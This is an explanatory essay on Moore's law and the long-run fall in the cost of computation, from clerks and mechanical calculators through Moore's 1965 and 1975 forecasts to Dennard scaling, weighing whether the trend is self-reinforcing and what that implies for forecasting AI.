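# Moore's law as a self-reinforcing process, and its use in forecasting AI

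## What the claim says and how doubling is measured

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on an economical computer chip doubles about every two years. It is named after Gordon Moore, who described the trend in 1965 and later co-founded the chip maker Intel. Computing has become cheaper along with it, and the fall in cost began long before chips, in the age of mechanical calculators. Some writers hold that the process is self-reinforcing because engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, so every improvement helps to bring about the next. This matters to people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems run on this hardware. If better machines do produce better machines, AI that can do an engineer's work might speed up the process.

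The best-known short statement of the idea comes from the physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), a popular book on the future of AI. Tegmark writes that once technology becomes twice as powerful, people can often use it to build technology "that's twice as powerful in turn". He says the cost of computation has halved "roughly every couple of years" for over a century, making it 10¹⁸ times cheaper than when his grandmothers were born. If everything else had become cheaper by the same factor, a hundredth of a cent would buy all the goods and services the world produces in a year.

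Tegmark's chart begins in 1900 and shows how much computing speed $1,000 bought in each period. According to an endnote, all the data before 2011 come from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who calls the persistent doubling "the law of accelerating returns". The chart is therefore not an independent check on Kurzweil, whose argument closely resembles Tegmark's.

### Transistors, chips and FLOPs

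A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. A small voltage on one contact controls whether current can pass between two others, and its on and off states represent the 1s and 0s of computer code. A few transistors wired together make a logic gate. One kind, the NAND gate, gives a 0 when both inputs are 1 and a 1 otherwise. Engineers can build any well-defined computation out of enough NAND gates, which is why the number of transistors matters.

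Manufacturers make an integrated circuit, or chip, by building many transistors and their wiring together on one piece of silicon. Intel's first microprocessor (a chip that holds a computer's central processor) came out in 1971 and had 2,300 transistors on 12 square millimetres. Tim Cross writes in *Double, double, toil and trouble* that a child with a decent microscope could have counted them.

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with fractional parts. Computing speed is measured in FLOP per second. Tegmark estimates that one FLOP corresponds to about 100,000 elementary logical operations, such as NAND.

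### The arithmetic of doubling

A fall by a factor of 10¹⁸ takes 59.8 halvings, since each factor of ten is 3.32 halvings. Over the roughly 115 years from 1900 to Tegmark's book, that is one halving every 1.9 years. "Every couple of years" is therefore a fair summary of his figure, but small differences in pace compound over so long a period. At exactly 2.0 years per halving, the total fall would be a factor of 2 × 10¹⁷, a fifth of what he reports.

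Writers on this subject switch freely between yearly percentages, doubling times and orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so it helps to be able to turn one into another. The link between them is the logarithmic growth rate, the yearly change in the natural logarithm of a quantity. If something grows by a fraction *g* each year, this rate is

*r* = ln(1 + *g*),

and the doubling time in years is 0.693/*r*, since 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. The time for a tenfold increase is 2.303/*r*, by the same reasoning. The computer scientists Gordon Bell and Jim Gray, in *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, put the growth of transistors per chip after 1972 at 60 percent a year. That gives *r* = 0.47 and a doubling time of just under 18 months. Ten such years multiply the number by 110, which they round to a hundredfold a decade.

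| Growth per year | Logarithmic growth rate | Doubling time | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.14 | 5.0 years | 16.5 years |
| 26% | 0.23 | 3.0 years | 10.0 years |
| 41% | 0.35 | 2.0 years | 6.6 years |
| 60% | 0.47 | 1.5 years | 4.9 years |
| 100% | 0.69 | 1.0 year | 3.3 years |

Orders of magnitude are the least intuitive of the three. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), a page by a research group that studies the future of AI, reports that computing power per dollar grew tenfold about every four years over a quarter of a century, and then tenfold every 10 to 16 years in the most recent six to eight years. The doubling time therefore lengthened from 1.2 years to between 3 and 5 years, a severe slowdown that is harder to see in the tenfold figures.

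A price falling by a given percentage each year takes less time to halve than a quantity growing by the same percentage takes to double. At 42 percent a year, the quantity doubles in two years, while the price halves in 1.3 years because each year's price is only 58 percent of the previous year's.

### Four quantities under one name

Moore counted components on chips, but over the following decades people applied his name to other measures as well. Ilkka Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) traces these changes. In the 1980s, the law became a doubling of transistors per chip every 18 months. At the start of the 1990s it became a doubling of microprocessor power, and later in that decade a doubling of the computing power that a fixed sum buys. *Prolegomena To Any Future Device Physics* (2021) quotes an engineer who calls Moore's law "a fluid idea". The law has referred to at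 least four quantities, which can change at different speeds or even in opposite directions.

"Moore's law" properly covers only the number of transistors per chip. Our World in Data's *Moore’s law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* gives 2,308 transistors for a microprocessor in 1971 and 58.2 billion for one in 2021, a doubling time of 2.03 years. If the count had doubled every 18 months, as in the popular version of the law, the 2021 chip would have had some 25 trillion transistors, about 400 times the actual number. Where the data include several processors for one year, Our World in Data's *Moore's law* (2023) plots the one with the most transistors. The line therefore follows record chips, which can be large and expensive.

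Cost per transistor is the price of a chip divided by the number of transistors on it. Bell and Gray observed that the price of a semiconductor factory seemed to double with each generation of chips, about every three years, but that cost per transistor still fell because factories produced so many chips. Cost per transistor doesn't always fall, however. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) compares the A100 and the H100, two successive Nvidia AI accelerators, which are chips built to do the arithmetic of neural networks in parallel. In about three years, transistor density rose by 50 percent, and the price per transistor rose too.

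Speed is the number of operations a processor completes per second. It depends on how many transistors the processor has, how fast they switch, and whether a program can keep them all busy at once. Until the 2000s, speed rose almost automatically with the transistor count because smaller transistors also switched faster.

Tegmark's chart shows computation per dollar, or price-performance, which is what most buyers care about. It rises when chips get cheaper or faster. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) illustrates this with Intel's consumer processors, whose prices fell by 42 percent a year between 2004 and 2013 while their performance improved by 29 percent a year. The two changes can safely be multiplied together only if the prices are sticker prices. Economists' price indices for processors usually correct for quality, and when they do, the fall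 in price already includes the gain in performance.

Price-performance also depends on what counts as an operation. Chips can do more operations per second when they work with numbers that have fewer digits, and *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* reports that such low-precision formats raised the price-performance of AI chips by up to a factor of ten. The unit also affects the long-run trend. AI Impacts finds that since the 1940s, instructions per second per dollar have grown tenfold about every 5 years and FLOP per second per dollar every 7.7 years, which are doubling times of 1.5 and 2.3 years. Progress also looks slower when measured by the price of whole computers rather than chips. Bell and Gray noted that complete computer systems improved in price by only about 20 percent a year, because better chips don't reduce the fixed costs of packaging and distribution.

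Tuomi concludes from these shifting versions that Moore's law never accurately described developments in microelectronics, and that it became popular partly because people could choose the interpretation and data that suited them. His case is strong against the 18-month versions, as the shortfall of 25 trillion transistors suggests, but weaker against the two-year version for transistors, at least over the whole half-century. However, the claim about self-reinforcing technology is mainly about computation per dollar, and success on transistor counts does not carry over to that measure.

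### A straight line and its cause

Tegmark's explanation is that "each step creates the next". His example is a human embryo just after conception. Each cell divides in two roughly once a day, so the number of cells runs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. What makes this exponential is that every cell present adds one more. The number of new cells per day is always equal to the number already there, and a thousand cells add a thousand in the time that one cell took to add one. In symbols, if *N* is the number of cells,

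d*N*/d*t* = *rN*, which has the solution *N*(*t*) = *N*₀e^(*rt*),

with *r* = 0.693 per day for a daily doubling. After ten days there are about a thousand cells, and after twenty about a million. Tegmark adds that every case of persistent doubling he knows of in nature has this same cause, including the rapid expansion of the very early universe in the theory of cosmic inflation.

On an ordinary scale, such growth looks flat for a long time and then shoots upward, but on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, it is a straight line. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) explains that a straight line on such a chart means the growth rate is constant. The line does not show why the rate is constant, and on that question Tegmark's inference from cells to computers needs more support than he gives it.

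Cells copy themselves, but people make chips, using factories, money and some help from computers. The millionth cell is also no harder to produce than the second, whereas a new generation of chips may well be harder to produce than the last. Computers can behave like the embryo only if the help they give grows fast enough to keep up with the difficulty, and it might not. A post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) points out that a ten-billion-fold improvement in computing has brought nothing like a ten-billion-fold improvement in the things people use computers for. In health, one of its examples, each doubling of computing power helps researchers to find drugs and evaluate treatments, but with sharply diminishing returns. Chip design could be like that too, and Tegmark's claim allows for this because he qualifies it with "often".

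An invented example shows how the same line can come from outside effort alone. Suppose that computers are of no use in designing chips, and that a thousand engineers halve the cost of computing in two years. The next halving takes 15 percent more work, but by then the industry has hired 15 percent more engineers, so it also takes two years. If the difficulty and the hiring both keep growing like this, the cost keeps halving every two years, and after half a century the industry employs about 33,000 engineers. Its cost chart is as straight as that of a process in which each step creates the next, even though no step in this industry helped bring about the next one.

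The two industries' charts would diverge only when something changed. If the invented industry's staff stopped growing, the next halving would take 2.3 years, the one after that 2.6 years, and so on. In an industry where computers supplied the growing effort, a hiring freeze would slow progress much less. A forecaster with only the chart cannot know which outcome to expect.

*Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2017) describes innovation that the industry coordinated across many branches of engineering, from materials and optics to factory automation. Circuit design and simulation, where computers help most directly, was only one of many kinds of work involved. Richard Jones's *Moore's Law, past and future* describes the law as an organising principle for an industry and its suppliers, and so a self-fulfilling prophecy. Tuomi calls the semiconductor industry "a laboratory of endogenous growth",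 by which he means that forces inside a cluster of related industries drove much of the development, while end users' needs played a small part. These accounts can all be partly true. Weighing them requires evidence about how many researchers and how much money the work took, and which tasks computers did at which time.

The claim raises three questions. The first is whether costs halved steadily. An average of 1.9 years over a century could conceal large changes in the rate, and Gray, in *What Next?*, saw three separate curves, with performance per price doubling every seven years before the transistor, every 2.3 years with early electronics and every year from 1985. The second is whether better computers caused the fall in costs or companies achieved it by paying for ever more research. The third is whether the fall continues, since AI Impacts recorded a slowdown but Tegmark replies that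 the laws of physics leave an enormous amount of room for improvement.

The implications for AI depend on the answers. Tegmark expects a tipping point at which machines become able to design AI and take over from humans the work of improving machines. The economist Robin Hanson, who quotes this passage in his review *Tegmark’s Book of Foom*, doubts that the change would be sudden, because technology has mostly advanced gradually. The history of computing bears on their dispute. If growing numbers of engineers produced the doublings, then AI that can replace engineers would add something new to the process. If computers have been doing a large share of the work all along, the old trend already includes part of that effect, and a forecaster who adds the full effect to the trend counts that part twice.

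## 1850 to 2006: the recorded cost of a calculation

In 1850, clerks did nearly all the world's arithmetic by hand. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus compared 253 devices and estimated that the price of a calculation fell about seven-trillion-fold between 1850 and 2006 as machines took over the work. Nearly all of that fall came after the early 1940s, which counts against the claim that the cost has halved every couple of years for more than a century.

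### From clerks to microprocessors

Mechanical calculators were curiosities for most of their history. Pascal built the first surviving one in 1642, and Nordhaus estimates that inventors had made fewer than a hundred working machines by 1800. The first to sell in any number, the arithmometer that Thomas de Colmar patented in 1820, was the size of an upright piano. Nordhaus tried a version of it and gave up after an hour without completing an addition. The business grew quickly only with the keyboard machines of the 1880s. Cumulative production rose from about 1,500 in 1890 to 8,200 in 1900 and 910,000 in 1920.

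These machines made clerks faster without replacing them. In 1909 the manufacturer Burroughs claimed that a clerk who needed nine minutes to list and add a column of figures by hand could do it in a minute and a half with an adding machine. A skilled abacus user could come close to that sixfold gain. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion added sets of fifty numbers in an average of 75 seconds, while the US Army's best operator in Japan took 120 seconds on an electric calculator.

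Herman Hollerith's electric punched-card tabulator, which the US census used in 1890, could only count. The operator pressed a grid of metal pins onto each card, and each pin that went through a hole closed a circuit and advanced a counter. In a government test in 1889, the machine processed 10,491 cards in five and a half hours, or about one every two seconds.

The big change came when engineers got rid of moving parts. Some machines of 1939–44 used relays, electrically operated switches whose contacts physically opened and closed. Vacuum tubes switched a current without moving anything. In *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011) put earlier relay machines at about a thousandth of the speed of ENIAC, the electronic computer that the US War Department announced in 1946. Transistors reached computers in the mid-1950s,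 and microprocessors followed in 1971.

### How to compare a clerk with a computer

Nordhaus set hand calculation at one unit of computing power. Somebody who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds works at that rate. For the earliest machines he had little to go on except the time they took to add, and where a machine couldn't multiply, he assumed repeated addition. One way to put such timings on the same scale as later computers is a formula by the roboticist Hans Moravec:

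power = [6 + log₂(memory) + (word length)/2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8].

Word length is the number of binary digits (bits) in the numbers the machine handles. The numerator represents the information that one operation delivers, and the denominator is the average time per operation when there are seven additions to each multiplication. For the clerk, the denominator is (49 + 80)/8 = 16.1 seconds. A five-digit number is about 16.6 bits long, and Nordhaus assigns hand calculation 3.3 bits of quick memory, which is one decimal digit. The numerator is then 6 + 1.7 + 8.3 = 16.0, so the clerk's power is almost exactly 1.

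For computers from the Second World War to about 1975, Nordhaus used a broader measure by Kenneth Knight of the RAND research organisation, which also counts the time spent on input and output. Knight worked from about 30 characteristics of each machine, according to The Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016). He covered 225 computers from 1944–63 and 63 more from 1963–67, and recorded cost as the seconds of computer time a dollar would rent. For modern machines, Nordhaus used benchmarks, standard sets of programs that do tasks such as compressing files, playing chess or simulating the spread of pollutants.

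The index uses conversion factors to link one measure to the next, so errors could build up along the chain. To check for this, Nordhaus had a colleague run a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell personal computer, which took 315 and 60 seconds respectively. By Moravec's formula, the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a clerk, while the chained index gave 410 billion. The difference of 15 percent matters little compared with the total increase.

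His costs include labour and other operating expenses as well as the machine. For the machine, he assumed a real interest rate of 10 percent a year, depreciation of another 10 percent a year and 2,000 hours of use a year. A $1,000 calculator thus costs $200 a year, or 10 cents an hour, before operating expenses. He then adjusted for inflation using the price index for the whole economy.

The data are weakest before 1945. Nordhaus found 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered the price and performance figures reasonably reliable for only 12, and estimates for early machines differ by as much as a factor of three. The Shape of Code's *How has the price of a computer changed over time?* points out that his measure also leaves out mass storage and input and output, which make up most of the cost of some systems. This matters less for the decades in which Nordhaus used Knight's measure.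 Nordhaus concedes that the benchmarks don't weight tasks by their economic importance, but he thinks his index, if anything, understates progress, because many of today's tasks were impossible a century ago at any price.

As Bell and Gray noted, whole computers become cheaper more slowly than the chips inside them. In late 2005, the processor accounted for only $218 of the price of an $809 Dell. Two academic studies that Nordhaus cites imply that personal computer prices halved about every 1.8 years in the 1990s, and the US government's index implies a halving every 2.4 years for 1990–2004. Nordhaus's own price of computing power halved every 1.2 years between 1990 and 2002. There is a similar gap in earlier data. The Shape of Code cites an index by the economist R. J. Gordon in which mainframe prices, adjusted for quality, fell 922-fold between 1951 and 1983, halving every 3.3 years. Nordhaus's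 price of computing power halved every 1.9 years between 1945 and 1980.

### The break around 1944

Nordhaus gives prices in 2006 dollars for a million units of calculation. A clerk who did one unit per second needed 278 hours to do a million, which cost about $458. The median device of 1900–39 did the same work for $91.60, and the median computer of 2000–06 did it for 1.37 × 10⁻¹⁰ dollars.

The ratio of the last two prices is 6.7 × 10¹¹, or about 39 halvings. The midpoints of the two periods are about 83 years apart, so the price halved every 2.1 years on average, much as Tegmark says. But the median for the 1940s was $25.70, less than two halvings below the figure for 1900–39. The other 37 halvings came afterwards, about one every year and a half.

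Nordhaus also fitted a line to the logarithm of the price and let its slope change in 1945 and every ten years after that. The rates in the table are logarithmic, so a decline of 74 percent a year takes a price of $100 to $48, not to $26, after one year.

| Period | Logarithmic rate of decline per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 115 years |
| 1945–55 | 45% | 1.5 years |
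| 1955–65 | 43% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–75 | 36% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–85 | 22% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–95 | 74% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 1.1 years |

The 0.6 percent estimate has a standard error of 1.0 percentage point, so the true rate before 1945 may well have been zero. Even at about 2.6 percent a year, the fast end of the 95 percent range, the price would have taken 27 years to halve. A separate test for a change in the trend gave 1944 as the most likely year, though the years on either side are also possible.

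Progress after the break was fast but uneven. The halving time doubled between 1945–55 and 1975–85, then fell to less than a year. When Nordhaus instead compared the medians of successive decades, the slowdown appeared earlier, in the 1960s and 1970s, and he left its timing and cause open. The table also shows that the price was halving every 18 months two decades before Moore's 1965 forecast about chips, so chips with ever more transistors can't have started the trend.

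### The dispute over 1900 to 1940

Other long-run series match Nordhaus's fairly well for the period since the 1940s, but differ from his and from one another for the four decades before that. Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, plotted the computing power that $1,000 bought and reported a thousandfold gain over hand methods between 1900 and 1940, then a millionfold gain by 1980. Kurzweil has claimed a doubling every three years for the early twentieth century, which would be a factor of 10,000 over forty years.

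In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014) could not find the sources for one of Kurzweil's charts or tell whether he had adjusted it for inflation. They instead used a series by Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee, which they extended to 2014. AI Impacts reads their chart as showing a gain of about 250-fold over the 48 years before the 1940s, or tenfold every 20 years.

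| Series | Main source of data | Doubling time before 1940 | Doubling time after 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | Historical records; Knight and McCallum after 1944 | 115 years | 1.5 years |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | Koh and Magee, who relied largely on Moravec | 6 years | 1.6 years |
| Moravec | His own list of 150 computers | 4 years | 2 years to 1980, then about 1 year |
| Kurzweil | Many lists, including Moravec's | 3 years | Shrinking steadily |
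| Sandberg and Bostrom | McCallum | No data | 1.7 years |

The agreement among the five series after 1940 is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because they share so much data. Koh and Magee took most of theirs from Moravec, and so did Nordhaus in the first version of his study. The source lists for two of Kurzweil's charts, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm, Calculations* and *Exponential Growth of Computing*, both include Moravec's computer data. McCallum's *CPU Price Performance 1944-2003* is the main collection that does not appear to draw directly on Moravec's. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom used it in 2008 and found a tenfold gain every 5.6 years, with a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 5.9. This supports the post-war rate but can't settle the dispute about earlier years, since McCallum's table begins in 1944.

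Part of the dispute is about what to count as cost. Moravec divides computing power by the price of the machine, whereas Nordhaus includes labour. The difference is small for an electronic computer, which runs millions of steps by itself, but a desk calculator needs a clerk to operate it. At the median speed of 1900–39, a million units took about 16 hours and the total cost equalled 31 hours' wages, so the operator's time could account for about half of it. In that case, even a free calculator would only have halved the cost. Rising wages also hid some of the progress. Between hand calculation and 1900–39, the cost fell fivefold in dollars but ninefold in hours of labour, from 278 to 31.

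Moravec adds to the confusion by measuring his thousandfold gain from hand methods, so it includes whatever advantage the calculators of 1900 already had. Nordhaus also disagrees with him about speed, putting the best machines before the war at only ten to a hundred times the speed of a clerk. In *The Progress of Computing* (2001), Nordhaus had similarly estimated that efficiency rose perhaps tenfold over the entire century before the war.

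Nordhaus's measure is better for the cost of getting a sum done, because it includes the clerk's wages, which customers had to pay. Moravec's measure suits the narrower question of how fast calculators themselves improved, which may have been a doubling every four to six years. Neither measure, nor Kurzweil's, shows costs halving every two years before 1940.

These early decades make a large difference to the total. If the price had kept falling at Nordhaus's 1995–2006 rate until 2015, it would have fallen by a factor of about 10¹⁵ since 1900–39. Tegmark's figure, based on Kurzweil's data, is 10¹⁸. The thousandfold difference is about as large as the gain Moravec reports for the years before 1940.

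### Memory, storage and energy

Memory also grew. The median machine in Nordhaus's sample had 266 bits of quick memory in 1900–39 and 16 billion in 2000–06, though the median fell by half between the 1970s and the 1980s, perhaps because the sample began to include small personal computers.

Memory and storage prices, which fell at different rates, show that steady exponential decline is common in information technology but not guaranteed. Muehlhauser and Rieber show that the capacity per dollar of DRAM, a computer's main working memory, grew almost exactly exponentially for many years and then slowed. According to a textbook they quote, by John Hennessy and David Patterson, manufacturers quadrupled the capacity of new DRAM chips every three years for two decades, but from 1998 only doubled it every two years. The price of SRAM, a faster kind of memory, fell steeply in the 1980s and more slowly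 afterwards. Hard disk prices fell at a steady rate for about 30 years, then rose after floods in Thailand damaged factories in 2011.

The record for energy is steadier. Koomey and colleagues divided the number of computations a machine could do in an hour at full load by the electricity it used, and found that computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009, or about 40 times. They added measured data on power use but took most of their performance figures from Nordhaus, so their result is only partly independent of his.

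Energy efficiency doubled every 1.35 years between 1946 and 1958, when computers still ran on vacuum tubes, compared with every 1.52 years for personal computers from 1975 to 2009. Heat made tubes unreliable, so designers had good reason to use smaller tubes and lower currents, which also made the machines faster. Improvement sped up during the switch to transistors, then slowed while computers used separate transistors rather than chips. In Electronic Design, Samuel Naffziger and Jonathan Koomey later described a "big slowdown" in efficiency gains after 2000. The series begins with ENIAC, so it doesn't cover the disputed earlier decades.

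### A steady rate or an average?

A gradual acceleration could look much like a sudden break when the early data are so sparse. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested this on Koh and Magee's data for storage, bandwidth and computation, each measured with and without cost. They kept only record-setting devices and fitted the curve

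ln *y*(*t*) = (1/λ) ln[1 + λ(α + β*t*)],

where *y* is performance and *t* is time. The constants α and β set its level and slope, and λ sets its shape. When λ is zero, this becomes an ordinary exponential with a constant doubling time. The growth rate at any moment is β/[1 + λ(α + β*t*)], so when λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year.

λ was clearly negative in all six series, and Nagy and colleagues could reject a constant rate. They could not tell whether the rate had risen gradually or jumped. Two straight lines with a break between them scored slightly better than the smooth curve in five of the six series, but the differences were too small to decide between them. They also warn that there is no good reason to allow one break but exclude more. Unlike Nordhaus, they do not treat their break dates as technological revolutions.

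The case for a break in computing is stronger than these curves alone suggest. Engineers replaced moving parts with electronics within a few years, and the median power in Nordhaus's sample rose from 18 units in 1900–39 to 1,670 in the 1940s and 118,000 in the 1950s. Smooth acceleration also fits poorly with the slow decade after 1975. "A halving every two years for a century" is therefore an average over a break. That rate is too fast for the decades before 1940 by any of these estimates and too slow for most of the period after 1945.

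The break also weakens the idea that, from 1900 onwards, each step created the next. Nordhaus estimates that in 1900 there was about a thousandth of a clerk's worth of machine computing power for every hour that Americans worked. By the middle of the century there was about one clerk's worth, and by 2005 about a trillion. Calculators in 1900 could hardly have sped up their own development much. Electronic computers could have, and the timing of the break fits with their having done so, but the switch to electronics would have caused a jump even if no engineer had ever used a computer.

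The post-war average is also a poor guide to any single decade. A forecaster in 1975 who projected the previous ten years forward would have expected computation to become 38 times cheaper by 1985, but by Nordhaus's estimates it became only 9 times cheaper. A forecaster who did the same in 1985 would have expected another factor of 9 by 1995, but the actual factor was about 1,700.

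## 1959 to 1975: Moore's forecast and why smaller transistors were better

The cost of computing had been falling fast for two decades when Gordon Moore made his forecast in 1965. He was director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of transistors, and the magazine *Electronics* had asked him what would happen to electronic components over the next ten years. His article, *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), is mainly an argument about cost. Moore expected chips to become the cheapest way to build electronics, although at the time a chip cost much more than the same circuit wired from separate parts, and the military was the main customer.

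### The cheapest size for a chip

Many potential buyers doubted that chips could ever be cheap. Moore (2006), in *Moore's Law at 40*, recalls that only 10 to 20 percent of individual transistors worked when they came off the production line. If each transistor worked with a probability of 0.2, independently of the others, the chance that all eight transistors on a chip worked would be 0.2⁸, or about one in 390,000. But the failures were not independent. Chris Mack, a specialist in printing circuit patterns onto silicon, explains in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* that a defect is a flaw at one spot on the silicon, so transistors close together tend to survive or fail together. In practice, makers got about the same share of working products from chips with eight transistors as from eight separate transistors.

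Defects still limit the size of a chip, because a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain one. Moore's argument rests on the balance between this limit and the savings from putting more components on each chip. In a simple circuit, extra components cost almost nothing because they fit on the same piece of silicon in the same package, so the cost per component is nearly inversely proportional to the number of components. Past a certain number, defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. In any given year, there is therefore a number of components per chip that minimizes the cost per component.

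A simple model, which is not Moore's own, shows the shape of the curve. Suppose that a chip costs $10 to make and package whatever its size, and that defects fall at random, on average one in the area that 50 components take up. The share of chips with *n* components that have no defect is then e^(−*n*/50), and the cost of each component on a working chip is

10 / [*n* × e^(−*n*/50)] dollars.

With ten components on a chip, each component costs $1.22. The cost per component falls to 54 cents at fifty components, then rises to 74 cents at a hundred and $2.73 at two hundred. If a cleaner factory halves the number of defects, the lowest cost per component halves to 27 cents, and it is reached at a hundred components instead of fifty.

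Moore estimated that in 1965 the cost per component was lowest on chips with 50 components. He expected that number to rise to about 1,000 by 1970, and the cost per component to fall by 90%. He saw no law of nature that would stop manufacturers from getting every chip to work, and thought they could greatly increase the share that worked through engineering, without fundamental research.

### A thousandfold extrapolation

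According to Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore based his forecast for 1975 on only five data points, which he had plotted in an internal Fairchild paper the year before. The earliest was a single transistor from 1959, of a new flat design that let engineers lay wires over the top of it. The latest was a chip with about 60 components that Fairchild had not yet put on sale. The number of components per chip had doubled roughly every year, and Moore extended that trend for another ten years, to 65,000. In Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore* (1997), he said that he had no real feeling for how precise this would be, and that precision didn't matter for the point he was making.

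Moore's forecast was nearly right. By 1975 he was at Intel, which was preparing memory chips with some 32,000 components, according to Mack. That was half the number he had forecast, or nine doublings in ten years where he had expected ten.

Moore was less accurate about how the industry would reach 65,000 components per chip. He argued that they would fit without any shrinking, since existing methods could already place components two-thousandths of an inch apart. At that spacing, a square inch holds 250,000 components, so a chip would need only about a quarter of a square inch. Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, stresses that finer printing played no part in this first version of the law. In practice, finer printing contributed nearly a third of the doublings.

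Moore recalls three forecasts by other people in the industry from a conference panel in 1964. One executive expected the industry to make 750 million logic gates a year in about a decade. Another expected 250,000 gates on each wafer, the disc of silicon on which manufacturers make many chips at once, and a third expected a finished wafer to cost $10. Together, these forecasts imply that the whole industry's output would cost $30,000 a year to make. The forecasts about technology and cost, one of which Moore had thought ridiculous, held up well, but the forecast of demand was far too low.

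### Why Moore slowed the forecast in 1975

Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) worked out where the growth had come from. The largest chips had about 20 times the area of the 1959 transistor. Manufacturers had also narrowed the lines on a chip, from about 25 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) in 1961 to 5 in 1975, and the gaps between them. This allowed about 32 times as many components in the same area. Together, the two changes account for a 640-fold increase. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "device and circuit cleverness", by which he mostly meant that engineers wasted less of the surface on wiring and on barriers between components.

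The factors multiply, so their contributions are easier to compare when converted into doublings.

| Source of growth, 1959–75 | Increase | Doublings | Share of all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20-fold | 4.3 | 27% |
| Finer lines | 32-fold | 5.0 | 31% |
| Cleverness | about 100-fold | 6.7 | 42% |
| Total | about 65,000-fold | 16.0 | 100% |

The figure for cleverness is the least certain, because Moore calculated it as whatever the other two factors left unexplained, and he took the total of 65,000 from the doubling trend. With the 32,000 components that Mack reports, cleverness would account for a factor of 50, which is still more than either of the other factors.

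Moore thought this contribution was nearly exhausted. The most advanced chip in his data was a charge-coupled device (CCD), a kind of memory that passes packets of electric charge along rows of tightly packed electrodes. It had almost no empty space left to remove, and he doubted that cleverness could add more than another factor of four. He saw no such limit for chip area or line width, so he expected growth to slow to about a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. The Computer History Museum links the slower rate to microprocessors, which were less dense than memory chips, but Moore did not give that reason in 1975.

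His figures imply slightly faster growth than he forecast, since a 640-fold increase over 16 years is a doubling every 1.7 years instead of the two he predicted. Moore later explained that he had rounded cleverness's share of the growth up to half for simplicity, which halves the number of doublings and so lengthens the doubling time from one year to two.

He also got the timing of the slowdown wrong. He knew Intel was developing larger CCD memories, so he assumed that yearly doubling would last about five more years. But radiation from the chips' own packaging could erase stored bits, Intel gave up on CCD memories after its first product, and the slowdown began immediately. "I knew too much," Moore wrote. Another extrapolation from the same talk was much further off. Moore had said that wafers were growing about as fast as chips and could be expected to keep growing, which a colleague later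 pointed out implied a 57-inch wafer by 2000. Wafers were 12 inches across when Moore told this story.

The popular 18-month version of the law matches neither of Moore's forecasts. "I never said 18 months," he told Scientific American. Flamm traces the figure to the quadrupling of DRAM capacity every three years. Semiconductor Engineering instead credits David House, an Intel executive, with changing the law around 1975. Doubling every 18 months was too fast for microprocessors but about right for memory chips, which are simpler to design because they repeat the same cell many times.

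### What happens when a transistor shrinks

Moore expected finer lines to keep increasing the number of components on a chip, but packing transistors closer together could have made chips too hot to use. He addressed this worry briefly in 1965, writing that a smaller circuit could run faster on the same power per unit of area. Robert Dennard's group at IBM worked out the full rule, now known as Dennard scaling. Dennard (1981) recalls that the project began in 1970, when the group wanted to take advantage of likely advances in lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) published the rule in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*.

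It applies to the MOS transistor, the type in nearly all modern chips. The gate, the contact that controls the current, sits on a thin layer of insulation above the silicon. Its voltage draws charge into the silicon, and this charge carries the current. The transistor's behaviour depends on the electric field, which is the voltage divided by the distance over which it acts. If engineers reduce every dimension and every voltage by the same factor, the field stays the same and the smaller transistor works like the larger one.

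The scaling factor from one generation of chips to the next is typically 0.7. The effects of this scaling follow from two relationships. The gate's capacitance, the charge it holds per volt, is proportional to the gate's area divided by the thickness of the insulation. The current is proportional to the square of the voltage, divided by that thickness, as long as the transistor keeps its proportions.

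| Quantity | Calculation | New value ÷ old value |
|---|---|---|
| Area per transistor | 0.7 × 0.7 | 0.49 |
| Transistors per unit of area | 1 / 0.49 | 2.04 |
| Capacitance | 0.49 / 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Current | 0.7² / 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Switching time | capacitance × voltage / current = 0.7 × 0.7 / 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Switching speed | 1 / 0.7 | 1.43 |
| Energy per switch | capacitance × voltage² = 0.7 × 0.49 | 0.34 |
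| Power per transistor | energy per switch × speed = 0.34 × 1.43 | 0.49 |
| Power per unit of area | 0.49 / 0.49 | 1.00 |

A chip of the same size now holds twice as many transistors, and each switches 43 percent faster, so the chip can do 2.9 times as many switching operations per second. It uses the same amount of electricity and gives off no more heat. As Mack points out, for a time engineers could shrink transistors without the usual trade-offs.

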